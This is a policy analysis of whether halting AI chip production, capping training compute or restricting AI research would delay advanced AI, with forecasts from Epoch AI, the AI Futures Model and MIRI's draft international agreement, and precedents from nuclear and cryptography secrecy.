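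The model predicts that, within both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families of language models, time horizon rises with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in each family. In a test of this prediction, the fit was good over about four orders of magnitude, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. The test supports the link between training compute and capability, but it cannot show whether research needs growing compute.

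They then estimated the effect of a slowdown milder than a halt, using OpenAI's projections that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. In this estimate, AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than without the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls after the slowdown begins.

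### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is that developers could use existing chips more fully. By the earlier rough estimate, OpenAI could devote half of its expected chips to a joint run about six times as large as the largest so far. The rest of the hundredfold increase would have to come from efficiency gains. If efficiency improved 3× a year, that would take 2.6 years, and the delay would shrink from 2.5 years to less than one. At 10× a year, it would take 1.2 years, about as long as with no halt. A company could do this only once, and would give up a lot of revenue and research.

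Longer runs would help less, because a developer mostly fixes its methods when a run begins. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that runs longer than about 8.6 months are not worthwhile, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake them. This assumes that efficiency improves 3× a year and that chips' computing per dollar improves 1.35× a year. Without better chips, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 11 months. Extending a three-month run to 11 months would provide 3.6 times as much computing, but the methods would be eight months older at the end. The net gain would be about 1.8×, or roughly six months of efficiency progress.

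Developers could also continue training an existing model instead of starting again. When effective compute has been growing 15× a year, most of a model's training is recent. Another year on the same chips, even with no better methods, would add 2.7 times as much effective training as the model had already received. If developers could do all their training this way, the 4.2-year wait would fall to about 3.4 years, but some improvements require a new design and training from scratch.

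Chip failures would lengthen the wait, from 4.2 to 4.6 years if a tenth of the installed chips failed each year.

The formula may also exaggerate the effect of a halt, because growth in training compute may slow anyway. In 2025, Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing 5× a year for only one or two more years. Companies could sustain that rate for a while by using a larger share of their chips for training, but OpenAI's total stock was growing only 2.2× a year. Epoch AI also estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it, because larger projects need new data centres, then new power plants, and eventually new chip factories. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

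Growth in training compute might slow to 2.2× a year even without a halt. In that case, a halt would delay the capability in the example by 1.8 years if algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, and by six months if it grows 10× a year. OpenAI's spending shows no such slowdown so far, as its commitments for 2026 are about triple its 2025 budget.

Companies would probably respond to a halt by spending more on algorithms, and developers with plenty of compute may have neglected ideas for saving it. The extra spending and any neglected ideas would raise efficiency growth above the slowed rates in the table, but probably not to the rate before the halt, since companies already had good reason to look for savings. AI systems that do research could raise the rate much further.

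Finally, nobody knows G. A dangerous capability might need only three times today's effective compute. The halt would then delay it by about seven months at 3× efficiency growth, or not at all if a company pooled its chips and trained the model immediately.

### A calculation with the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's more detailed model simulates how compute and research effort lead to better AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the milestones it forecasts, which include an "automated coder", an AI system that fully automates programming, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The original version of the model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder, which corresponds to G in the simple formula.

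One of the model's developers ran it with growth in both experiment and training compute switched off from a chosen date. The calculation was informal and used an unreleased version of the model, with parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project:

| Compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Wait after the stop | From automated coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
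| Never | 2030 | – | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | About 12 years instead of 3 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 2.2 years instead of 1.2 | 4 years |

Waiting two years to impose the freeze reduces the delay in reaching the automated coder from about nine years to one. By 2029, companies in the simulation have many more chips and little progress left to make before the automated coder. The later freeze still triples the time from automated coder to superintelligence. The true increase is probably slightly larger, because the model does not include AI systems speeding up the development of better chips, which would shorten that time without a freeze.

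A simplified version of the calculation shows where the fourfold slowdown in the 2027 case comes from:

1. Ten times as much experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5×. This figure comes from interviews and surveys.
2. A hundred times as much coding labour raises research effort about 2×. The calculation uses 3× to allow for other research staff.
3. Without a freeze, experiment compute would grow 2× to 3× a year and staff 1.5× to 2×. Compute would therefore raise research effort by 1.3× to 1.55× a year, and staff by 1.1× to 1.2×.
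4. On a logarithmic scale, compute provides about 70% of the growth in research effort. Freezing it would eventually reduce the rate of efficiency gains to about 30% of what it would otherwise have been.
5. The decline is gradual. Over the first 12 years, efficiency improves at about half its normal rate on average.
6. Efficiency accounts for roughly half of all progress and growth in training compute for the rest. The freeze removes the second half and slows the first by half, so progress continues at about a quarter of its old speed.

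The simple formula gives the same fourfold slowdown if efficiency and training compute both grow 5× a year before the halt and the rate of efficiency growth then halves.

Several of these steps are uncertain. The average in step 5 comes from a rough curve that an AI system drew, and the developer marked it as possibly wrong. Ho and Whitfill's formula gives compute more weight, which would raise the 2.5× in step 1 to 4.6× and make a freeze more effective. The simplified version also ignores AI systems taking over research and the limit that scarce experiment compute would put on them, but the developer expects these two effects to roughly cancel. In the full model, extra coding labour alone can never raise research effort more than 15-fold.

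The forecast dates have also moved earlier. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A later update moved the project's forecasts slightly earlier again. A freeze at the start of 2027 would now come about a year and a half before the expected automated coder, which resembles the 2029 case more than the 2027 one. On those forecasts, the model probably implies a delay of one to a few years rather than nine.

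### Other estimates

Informal estimates of the slowdown vary less than the formula might suggest. In one estimate, about half of algorithmic progress comes from hardware growth, so a freeze removes the direct contribution of compute and half that of algorithms. This leaves about a quarter of the original speed, as in the AI Futures calculation for 2027. A more pessimistic guess is that ending all processor production worldwide would make timelines 1.3 to 3 times as long, adding no more than a few years. It is based on the view that existing chips are already enough to produce AI far beyond humans in most respects.

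Estimates for other policies differ more. Some supporters of restricting compute supply think heavy restrictions could delay more capable AI by 15 to 30 years while algorithms kept improving. At the low end, *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that a year without new data-centre construction might delay the most capable AI by only months. Existing data centres would keep running, and companies would put the money into research or prepare power supplies for when construction resumed.

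Another calculation with a modified AI Futures Model compares freezing the compute that a company uses for research and training with cutting it to a tenth on the same date and then freezing it. After the cut, the company takes about six times as long to get from one milestone to the next as it would after the freeze alone (80% interval: 3.5 to 8). So a policy that also retired most existing chips would delay AI much more than a production halt alone.

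### What happens when production resumes

If a halt ended, progress would speed up because developers could run better algorithms on newly made chips. Whether capability would also jump depends on how quickly they could add hardware. Under a cap on training runs, by contrast, factories would keep making chips, so more hardware would be available when the cap ended.

Suppose that either policy lasts three years, that efficiency keeps rising 3× a year, and that training compute otherwise grows 5× a year. The table counts effective compute relative to the largest run at the start:

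| Policy | End of year 3, policy still in force | As soon as the policy ends | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 3,375× | 3,375× | About 50,600× |
| Production halt | 27× | 27× | 405× |
| Cap on training runs | 27× | 3,375× | About 50,600× |

While they last, the cap and the halt have the same effect on the largest runs. When the cap ends, developers can use three years' worth of new chips at once, so effective compute jumps 125-fold and the delay disappears. There is no such jump after a halt, because developers have only the old chips, which already run the best available methods. Effective compute then grows 15× a year instead of 3×, but from a lower level. A three-year halt therefore delays later capabilities by about 1.8 years, or 1.2 years if efficiency grows 10× a year. By the same reasoning, a one-year halt would cause a lasting delay of five to seven months.

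This assumes that chip production returns immediately to its old path. Production could instead grow faster than before for a while. Companies that had been unable to buy chips for years would have money to spend, and perhaps finished buildings with power already connected. Chip designers could have kept working during the halt, so the first new chips might be several generations better. If these advantages let developers enlarge their training runs 25-fold in the first year instead of fivefold, they would recover one of the three lost years of compute growth.

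During the halt, researchers might also find methods that work best in larger training runs. These methods would have their full effect only when runs grew again, adding to the gain from more chips. Nobody can say how large this added gain would be, because researchers could not test the methods at the larger scale while production was stopped.

The time needed to restart factories is the main reason to expect a slower recovery. Epoch AI's lead-time estimates are for expanding production, but they give some idea of how long a restart would take if machines had worn out or staff had left. Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months to get the equipment, and building a leading factory from scratch takes four to five. A new factory also tends to produce a low share of usable chips at first. If governments had kept the factories intact, or allowed them to make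 other products, the restart would be much quicker. Once chips were available, companies could install them quickly. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size usually takes one to two years.

A leap after a cap on training is easier to foresee, but its size is also uncertain. One calculation for a three-year pause in training assumes three new generations of chips, each offering four times as much computing per dollar, for a total gain of 64×. It also assumes an equal gain from algorithms and a doubling of spending every year. The first training run after the pause would then have about 32,000 times as much effective compute as the last one before it.

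The calculation assumes that chip progress does not depend on AI companies' plans. If those companies could not train larger models, they would buy fewer chips, and manufacturers would have less reason to pay for new designs and factories. But customers would still need chips to run existing models, so demand would not collapse. The 32,000× gain also includes some efficiency that developers could have used under a cap, since a cap on the size of training runs still allows better methods within that size.

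Other technologies give some reason to doubt that a pause in AI would lead to a sudden advance afterward. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for past cases where unused hardware had built up and then allowed such an advance, and its short answer was "No." A reader of that work suggested that AI may be different. Most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, so a pause leaves nothing to catch up with. AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This argument applies to a cap on training but not to a production halt, which stops the supply of cheaper compute.

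The risk from stockpiled chips is greatest when a policy also holds back algorithms. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Their agreement slows algorithmic progress and steers development so that most improvement comes from more training compute, which requires more chips. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from Forethought, estimates that if such an agreement broke down, the many chips available would make a software intelligence explosion about 25 times as fast in 2033 as it would have been without the delay, and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

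Those speeds are probably too high, because research depends on more than compute. If an experiment takes a week and the next one depends on its result, running other experiments on more chips will not shorten that week. But even a much smaller acceleration would leave governments little time to respond. After a production halt, a government that broke the agreement would have its old chips and improved algorithms, but it would have to restart its factories before it could add more chips.

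## Does a production halt need limits on research as well?

A production halt alone would probably delay more capable AI by between a few months and several years. A government that wanted a longer delay could restrict research, or it could try to avoid that by adding more limits on hardware, such as retiring old chips or capping the size of training runs.

### The case for restricting research

Barnett says that holding AI back for more than a few months would likely require limits on research. He is referring to a regime that caps the compute used in each training run. Such a cap works only if advanced models need clusters large enough to monitor and models trained below the cap are not dangerous. Both conditions become harder to meet as efficiency rises.

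How soon this happens depends on how far the cap is below the compute a dangerous model needs. If such a model needs twice as much compute as the cap allows, efficiency gains of 3× a year close the gap in less than eight months, and gains of 10× a year close it in less than four. If it needs 100 times as much, closing the gap takes 4.2 years at 3× and two years at 10×. Barnett's "few months" is therefore right if the gap is small but too pessimistic if it is large, and nobody knows how large it is.

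The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider it unavoidable, because algorithms would keep improving if only hardware were limited.

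They worry about sudden advances as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut compute requirements by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention could weaken an agreement with little warning. An approach to AI unlike today's might need so few chips that hardware limits would hardly affect it.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that another invention like the transformer would do less damage under a low cap on training runs than under a production halt alone, which would let developers use it at today's full scale.

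### The case for a halt on its own

Others think a halt is worth having without research limits, because slower progress would still leave more time before dangerous AI is built. Knaan Harpaz wants that time for safety research, and some supporters value the extra years even if somebody eventually builds dangerous AI. A halt is also easier to enforce than a research ban, since inspectors would watch a few factories instead of thousands of people.

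Supporters also see a halt as a first step. It would signal that governments consider the technology dangerous, and legislators who had passed one measure could add others. Even people who want research limits accept that restrictions can be introduced in stages. Scher and colleagues outline a plan that starts with transparency and builds up to the full agreement, and Barnett's recommendations for now, such as tracking chips, do not include research limits.

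However, the order matters because governments cannot make researchers forget a method. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. If governments halted production and added research limits two years later, the efficiency gained in between would remain. At 3× a year, that would be a ninefold gain.

### The case against starting

Critics draw the opposite conclusion from rising efficiency. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which quotes her, lists three ways around a threshold. A developer can let a model reason for longer, distil a stronger model, or fine-tune an existing one, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of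 pre-training. Developers could still do all three under a production halt. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* objects to a freeze on construction for much the same reason.

Hooker's objection is stronger against compute thresholds than against a production halt. A government that sets a threshold has to guess in advance how much compute is dangerous. A halt doesn't require that guess, and it would slow every developer that needs more chips. But because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, nobody can say how much the delay would help.

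Rising efficiency is a reason to expect a limited delay, but a critic of a production halt also has to show that the delay isn't worth the harm the halt would do. That harm could be large. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and hurt industry and financial markets, and a production halt would do some of the same damage.

### Retiring existing chips

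A government could shrink the installed base of chips as well as freeze it. Krueger's plan to dismantle the supply chain would do this quickly, and the "hardwired pause" would do it gradually. Scrapping nine-tenths of the chips would offset about two years of efficiency gains at 3× a year, or one year at 10×. The benefit would be larger than this, because researchers would also have fewer chips for experiments.

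But scrapping chips once does not stop efficiency from rising afterwards. If efficiency rose 3× a year, governments would have to retire two-thirds of the remaining chips every year to keep total effective compute constant. Starting from 40 million H100-equivalents, about 500,000 would remain after four years. If efficiency rose 10× a year, only 4,000 would remain after the same period, leaving hardly any to serve customers.

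Governments can also retire only the chips they find. Barnett expects smuggled chips and military data centres to be the hardest to track, and he stresses that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. If one per cent of 40 million H100-equivalents went untracked, that would be 400,000, more than twice as many as the Grok 4 run would need to finish in 90 days. That many chips would be hard to hide in one place, but easier to hide across many small sites.

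Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They still prefer to monitor chips, because people could then keep using today's AI systems. Their draft lets factories continue making AI chips, subject to tracking and possibly annual limits. They would ban production only if tracking proved impossible.

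*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes production quotas, modelled partly on those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances. A quota smaller than the number of chips that fail each year would slowly reduce the number in use, without anyone having to confiscate them.

### A training threshold that falls

A training threshold is a legal limit on the total FLOP a developer may use to train one model. It would stop developers from pooling the existing chips for ever larger runs, which a production halt would allow. The MIRI draft combines several thresholds with a limit on clusters:

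| Activity | Limit in the MIRI draft | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Owning a cluster of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored sites |

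The ban would cover training runs that use more than one five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that limit. Scher and colleagues set it this low partly as a buffer against better algorithms. They also limit further training of existing models, because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those are free to download, so governments could not recall them.

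The buffer shrinks as efficiency rises. To keep the same capabilities out of reach, governments would have to divide the threshold by the efficiency gain every year. The table also shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites, would take to reach each threshold. It uses the draft's assumptions, under which they take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

| Years after the start | Threshold at 3× a year (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Threshold at 10× a year (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
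|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 10^23 | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks | 10^22 | 7 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 10^21 | 18 hours |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 10^20 | 1.8 hours |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | 10^19 | 11 minutes |

At 3× a year, the ban would cover nearly everything above today's monitoring level of 10^22 FLOP after about four years. At 10× a year, it would do so after two years, and would forbid runs smaller than the experiments behind the original transformer after five. Neither rate is a forecast, because runs this small would miss gains that depend on scale.

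Proposals disagree about where to set a limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti and Aguirre, in separate proposals, would allow up to 10^27. Four of the eight set no training limit. The gap between 10^24 and 10^27 equals about six years of efficiency gains at 3× a year, or three years at 10×.

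Someone also has to decide when to lower the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that would lower it whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. This method always lags, because the panel can act only after someone has trained the more efficient model. Scher and colleagues would shorten the lag by having inspectors examine the code and data of every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The head of the agreement's technical body could also lower a threshold immediately for 30 days.

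Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a cap on training compute "will not pause AI development", since data and algorithms would still improve. Finke focuses mainly on how such an agreement should end, and imagines governments raising the cap in steps as the risks decline. But as training becomes more efficient, a fixed cap allows more capable models each year, so governments would have to lower it to keep the limit equally strict.

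### Smaller clusters and more owners

As algorithms become more efficient, governments also have to monitor smaller groups of chips. If efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). It concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a lot of hardware from the beginning.

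Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents because a cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own one. They say governments might later have to lower the limit to eight. If the limit had to fall as fast as compute requirements, it would drop from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years if requirements fell 3× a year, and in just over a year if they fell 10×.

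Decentralised training could force governments to act sooner. About 25 participants trained Covenant-72B together over the internet. If 25 owners of 16 H100s each pooled their chips with no loss of efficiency, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month, instead of the two years it would take one owner alone. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit further, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he thinks skilled groups might evade these measures.

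Each reduction in the chip limit extends it to people who have less to do with dangerous AI. A limit of 10,000 chips affects large companies, and a limit of 100 also affects universities and start-ups. Limits below that begin to affect small firms and hobbyists, most of whom use their chips for ordinary work. Inspectors would have far more sites to visit and would find far fewer violations at each.

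If one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model, hardware limits would fail altogether. People already own such chips, and factories could keep making more unless a halt to AI chip production covered consumer chips too. Governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable".

That point may be far away. Suppose a consumer chip is a tenth as fast as an H100 and its owner is willing to run it for a year. Under the draft's assumptions, training a model on it that now takes 10^27 FLOP would require a 320,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. That would take about 11 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, or five and a half if it improves 10× a year. For a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP, the wait would be about five years at the slower rate or two and a half at the faster one.

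Nobody knows whether efficiency can rise that far. Scher and colleagues argue that there is plenty of room for improvement, since people learn from much less data than today's AI systems do. But the model would also have to fit into a consumer chip's small memory.

### Rationing experiments

Governments could try to slow efficiency gains by rationing the compute companies use for experiments. They might allow each company a fixed number of chip-hours for research and reserve the rest for customers. Inspectors could enforce this partly by checking that the chips reserved for customers are connected only by slow cables. Training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so these chips could still serve customers but could not easily train a large model. Slow links would do less to prevent reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

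Judging by Barnett's 2025 study, only a very tight limit on computing power would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to combine such a limit with legal restrictions.

Under the assumptions in the MIRI draft, 16 H100s could repeat all the experiments behind the original transformer in about 40 minutes. To prevent that invention, a ration would have had to stop people from using even 16 chips. A looser ration might still have prevented later tests in larger models.

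Scher and colleagues therefore add a list of approved methods that developers would have to use in any run above 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would then judge methods as well as count chip-hours, so rationing would also limit research.

### Length, efficiency and date

Whether a production halt needs research limits depends first on how long governments want it to work. If a capability needs G times the effective compute of today's largest run, and governments want to keep it out of reach for T years, algorithmic efficiency can rise by at most a factor of G^(1/T) a year:

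| Years out of reach | Highest tolerable gain if G is 10 | If G is 100 | If G is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2× a year | 10× | 32× |
| 5 | 1.6× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| 10 | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.0× |
| 20 | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.4× |

When G is 100, a halt could work for two years without research limits even if efficiency rose 10× a year. To last five years, it would need efficiency gains below 2.5× a year. A shortage of experiment compute might slow gains to that rate if they were 3× a year before the halt, but probably not if they were 10×.

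A ten-year halt could tolerate only the 1.6× annual gain in algorithmic efficiency measured in small experiments, which leave out post-training. For a 20-year halt to hold, efficiency would have to rise slightly more slowly than 1.3× a year, the rate Ho and Whitfill's formula gives if compute is frozen and hiring continues. A 20-year halt would therefore almost certainly need limits on research as well.

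These figures assume that no developer enlarges its training runs. If a developer pooled chips for a run six times as large as today's largest, the tolerable rate for five years would fall from 2.5× to 1.8×. A training threshold could prevent such a run without restricting research, so it makes sense to add one before any research limits.

Delaying the halt by a year would also make research limits much harder to avoid. Effective compute has been growing by roughly 15× a year, assuming algorithmic efficiency rises 3× a year. After one more year at that pace, a capability that now needs 100 times the effective compute of the largest training run would need only about seven times that of the new largest run. A halt that began then could keep that capability out of reach for five years only if efficiency rose less than 1.5× a year.

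By then, AI systems would also be doing more of the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing systems could speed up AI research much, so their draft could leave inference largely unrestricted. Anthropic now estimates that AI systems lead about a quarter of its research and development, which makes that choice harder to justify.

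## What would limits on research forbid, and could they be enforced?

Besides capping training runs and clusters, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would make models much more capable or greatly reduce the compute needed
- methods for training one model across many sites, if they would allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities
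- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The first restriction would slow the efficiency gains that undermine a production halt. The last two would matter less while no factory was making AI chips, but they would stop designers from preparing much better chips for when production resumed.

A technical body under the agreement would classify restricted research as either controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or prohibited, which would have to stop. Member countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities. The body could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the limits on training.

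Every member country would have a representative in the division that interprets these rules. The division could propose changes to the definition of restricted research, but either the United States or China could veto them. As with training thresholds, the head of the body could make emergency changes for 30 days, after which they would lapse unless both countries approved them. Being able to change the definition would help the rules keep up with new methods, but it would also make it hard for researchers to know whether a project that was legal when they started would stay legal until they finished.

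### Four borderline cases

Better optimisers, the rules for updating a model's weights during training, seem an obvious target, and the draft names optimisers among the methods used to create frontier models. But it does not say how large an improvement must be to count. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a better optimiser raised efficiency 1.67×, which some officials might consider too small to ban. Yet even four independent gains of 1.3× multiply to 2.9×, about a year of progress at the 3× rate. If officials banned every small gain, they would also have to police people who train ordinary image classifiers, since those need optimisers too.

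The draft's list of approved methods would partly solve this problem, because monitored runs could not use a new optimiser until the technical body had approved it, whether or not inventing it had been legal.

A faster attention routine is harder to classify. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* gives FlashAttention as an example of algorithmic progress. The routine saves time but hardly any FLOP, so a limit counted in FLOP would not capture the improvement. Yet if it let 16 H100s do 50% more work per hour, they would perform 10^24 FLOP in 16 months instead of two years. The same routine makes existing models cheaper to run, which the draft is meant to allow. Officials could restrict such work but let engineers do it for approved models, but anyone who obtained the code could use it for training.

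The draft explicitly restricts methods for training across distant sites, but even here the purpose of the research can be unclear. Google's researchers developed Decoupled DiLoCo partly to keep large runs going when chips fail, which would be useful inside a monitored data centre. The same method could help someone link small, unmonitored clusters.

A ban on this research would also come late. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers describes simulations by Robi Rahman, who found that developers could already exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using groups of chips too small to trigger monitoring. Passing 10^26 FLOP this way would require just under $4 billion of hardware. Governments could forbid further improvements, but the methods behind that estimate are already public.

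The last case is an interpretability result that also improves training. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model, often to make it safer. Suppose one of them works out which training examples teach a model to deceive people. A developer could use the same technique to find the examples that teach it mathematics, and train on more of those. The draft restricts research according to its effect, so publishing the result could be illegal even though the researcher was working on safety.

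Nobody could have classified this project correctly before it began, so the draft would require each country to provide a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries. An honest researcher would then not have to choose between publishing a result and hiding it, but a useful safety finding might reach only a few officials.

### How inspectors would look for violations

Inspectors would have to monitor people as well as chips. Under the draft, each country would keep a record of researchers in fields close to the restricted ones and where they worked. American and Chinese officials would interview these researchers, and a researcher's own government could send an observer to prevent misconduct. That observer could also intimidate a researcher who had something to report.

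Scher (2026) lists 28 possible measures in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Whistleblower schemes need no new technology, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission provides a model for paying informants. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft would add asylum for informants and their families, and would void any contract that stopped them from speaking.

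A government running a secret project could block or alter an informant's messages. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that employees should instead be able to visit a building that the other side has secured. Inspectors could check the employees' identities by looking at their publications and testing whether they had the knowledge their jobs required.

Intelligence agencies would find AI research harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme, which needs uranium or plutonium and large plants to produce them. AI research has little physical footprint beyond data centres and chips, and many experiments need few chips. But researchers also leave other evidence, such as notes, hiring records and payments for rented chips.

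At known companies, an AI system could read code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Scher also proposes that inspectors examine the code for training runs on monitored clusters. A secret group might invent a method on a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit. If it rented a monitored one, the unfamiliar method in its code would expose the group.

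Under the draft, inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consent of both the United States and China, so either country could block inspections on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections that the host country cannot refuse, although no country has ever requested one.

### How many people could contribute

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, which would be few enough to interview. If one inspector could interview 400 people a year, 175 inspectors could interview all 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences. Interviewing 10 million people would take 25,000 inspectors.

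The draft's figures show how much depends on whom one counts:

| Group | Rough number |
|---|---|
| People whom one laboratory head would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge compute budget | Under 150 |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of the leading AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

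The figure of 5,000 is a rough estimate. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in reports on six companies' models, then allowed for companies that do not publish such lists. The count is from 2025, and the leading companies have been hiring quickly.

A count of company staff leaves out people elsewhere who could do the research. The optimiser Muon came out of a public competition that used eight H100s, and about half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study would have been possible with no more hardware than that. Companies and small groups also still publish research on distributed training, as Barnett points out, so outsiders can start from methods close to the frontier.

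Scher's estimate is therefore more convincing for people who can build a frontier model than for people who can invent something useful for one. AI systems that write code and run experiments probably increase the number of possible inventors, because people need less training to use them than to do the work themselves.

A ban could still slow progress without reaching everyone. Most researchers want a legal job and colleagues who respect them, and investors would not pay for criminal research. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut the total effort put into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. What this would do to efficiency depends on how closely progress follows effort. The table compares two assumptions, one in which the growth rate of efficiency falls in proportion to effort and one in which it falls with the square root of effort:

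| Efficiency gain per year before the ban | Effort left | Gain if progress is proportional to effort | Gain if progress follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10% | 1.12× | 1.4× |
| 3× | 1% | 1.01× | 1.12× |
| 10× | 10% | 1.26× | 2.1× |
| 10× | 1% | 1.02× | 1.26× |

If a capability needs 100 times today's effective compute, a halt can delay it for ten years only if efficiency rises less than about 1.6× a year. All but one of these cases meet that condition, so even a research ban with many violators could make a production halt last much longer. But Scher calls his guess speculative, and an average is a poor guide to a single well-funded government project that keeps all its results. The calculation also leaves out research by AI systems.

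### What happened when governments restricted other research

Earlier restrictions on dangerous research have a mixed record. Scher and colleagues cite several of them, but caution that these precedents show such rules are possible, not that they will work.

In 1946, the United States made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. The rule covered private citizens' own discoveries as well as government files, so lawyers call such information "born secret". Congress loosened the law in 1954 to allow a civilian nuclear industry. Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949, with help from spies. Relatively few countries have built nuclear weapons since, in large part because of treaties and the difficulty of making the material for a bomb.

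The Progressive, an American magazine, tested the "born secret" rule in 1979 when it planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced the explanation together largely from public sources. A judge blocked publication for several months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

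As in the Progressive case, an outsider can learn a lot about AI research from public work. But readers of the Progressive article could not make a hydrogen bomb because they had no plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas someone who downloads a better training method can use it the same day on whatever chips they own. Nuclear secrecy also began when the government employed most of the experts and owned the laboratories, while AI methods are already spread across companies and universities in many countries.

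Cryptography is a closer match because it also consists of mathematics and software. The US government treated encryption as a weapon under its export rules until 1996, and it used a 1951 law to impose secrecy orders on hundreds of cryptography patents. Neither measure kept strong encryption from the public. In 1977, a National Security Agency employee warned that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference might break the export rules, but researchers presented their work anyway. Encryption software later spread abroad over the internet, while American companies complained that the rules gave foreign competitors an advantage.

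AI researchers publish openly, as cryptographers did, and companies have an even stronger commercial interest in AI research than they had in encryption. Two differences make a ban on AI research somewhat more promising. The most valuable training methods need large clusters that inspectors could watch, whereas strong encryption can run on an ordinary computer. The MIRI draft also depends on China and most other countries joining, while the United States imposed its encryption rules largely alone.

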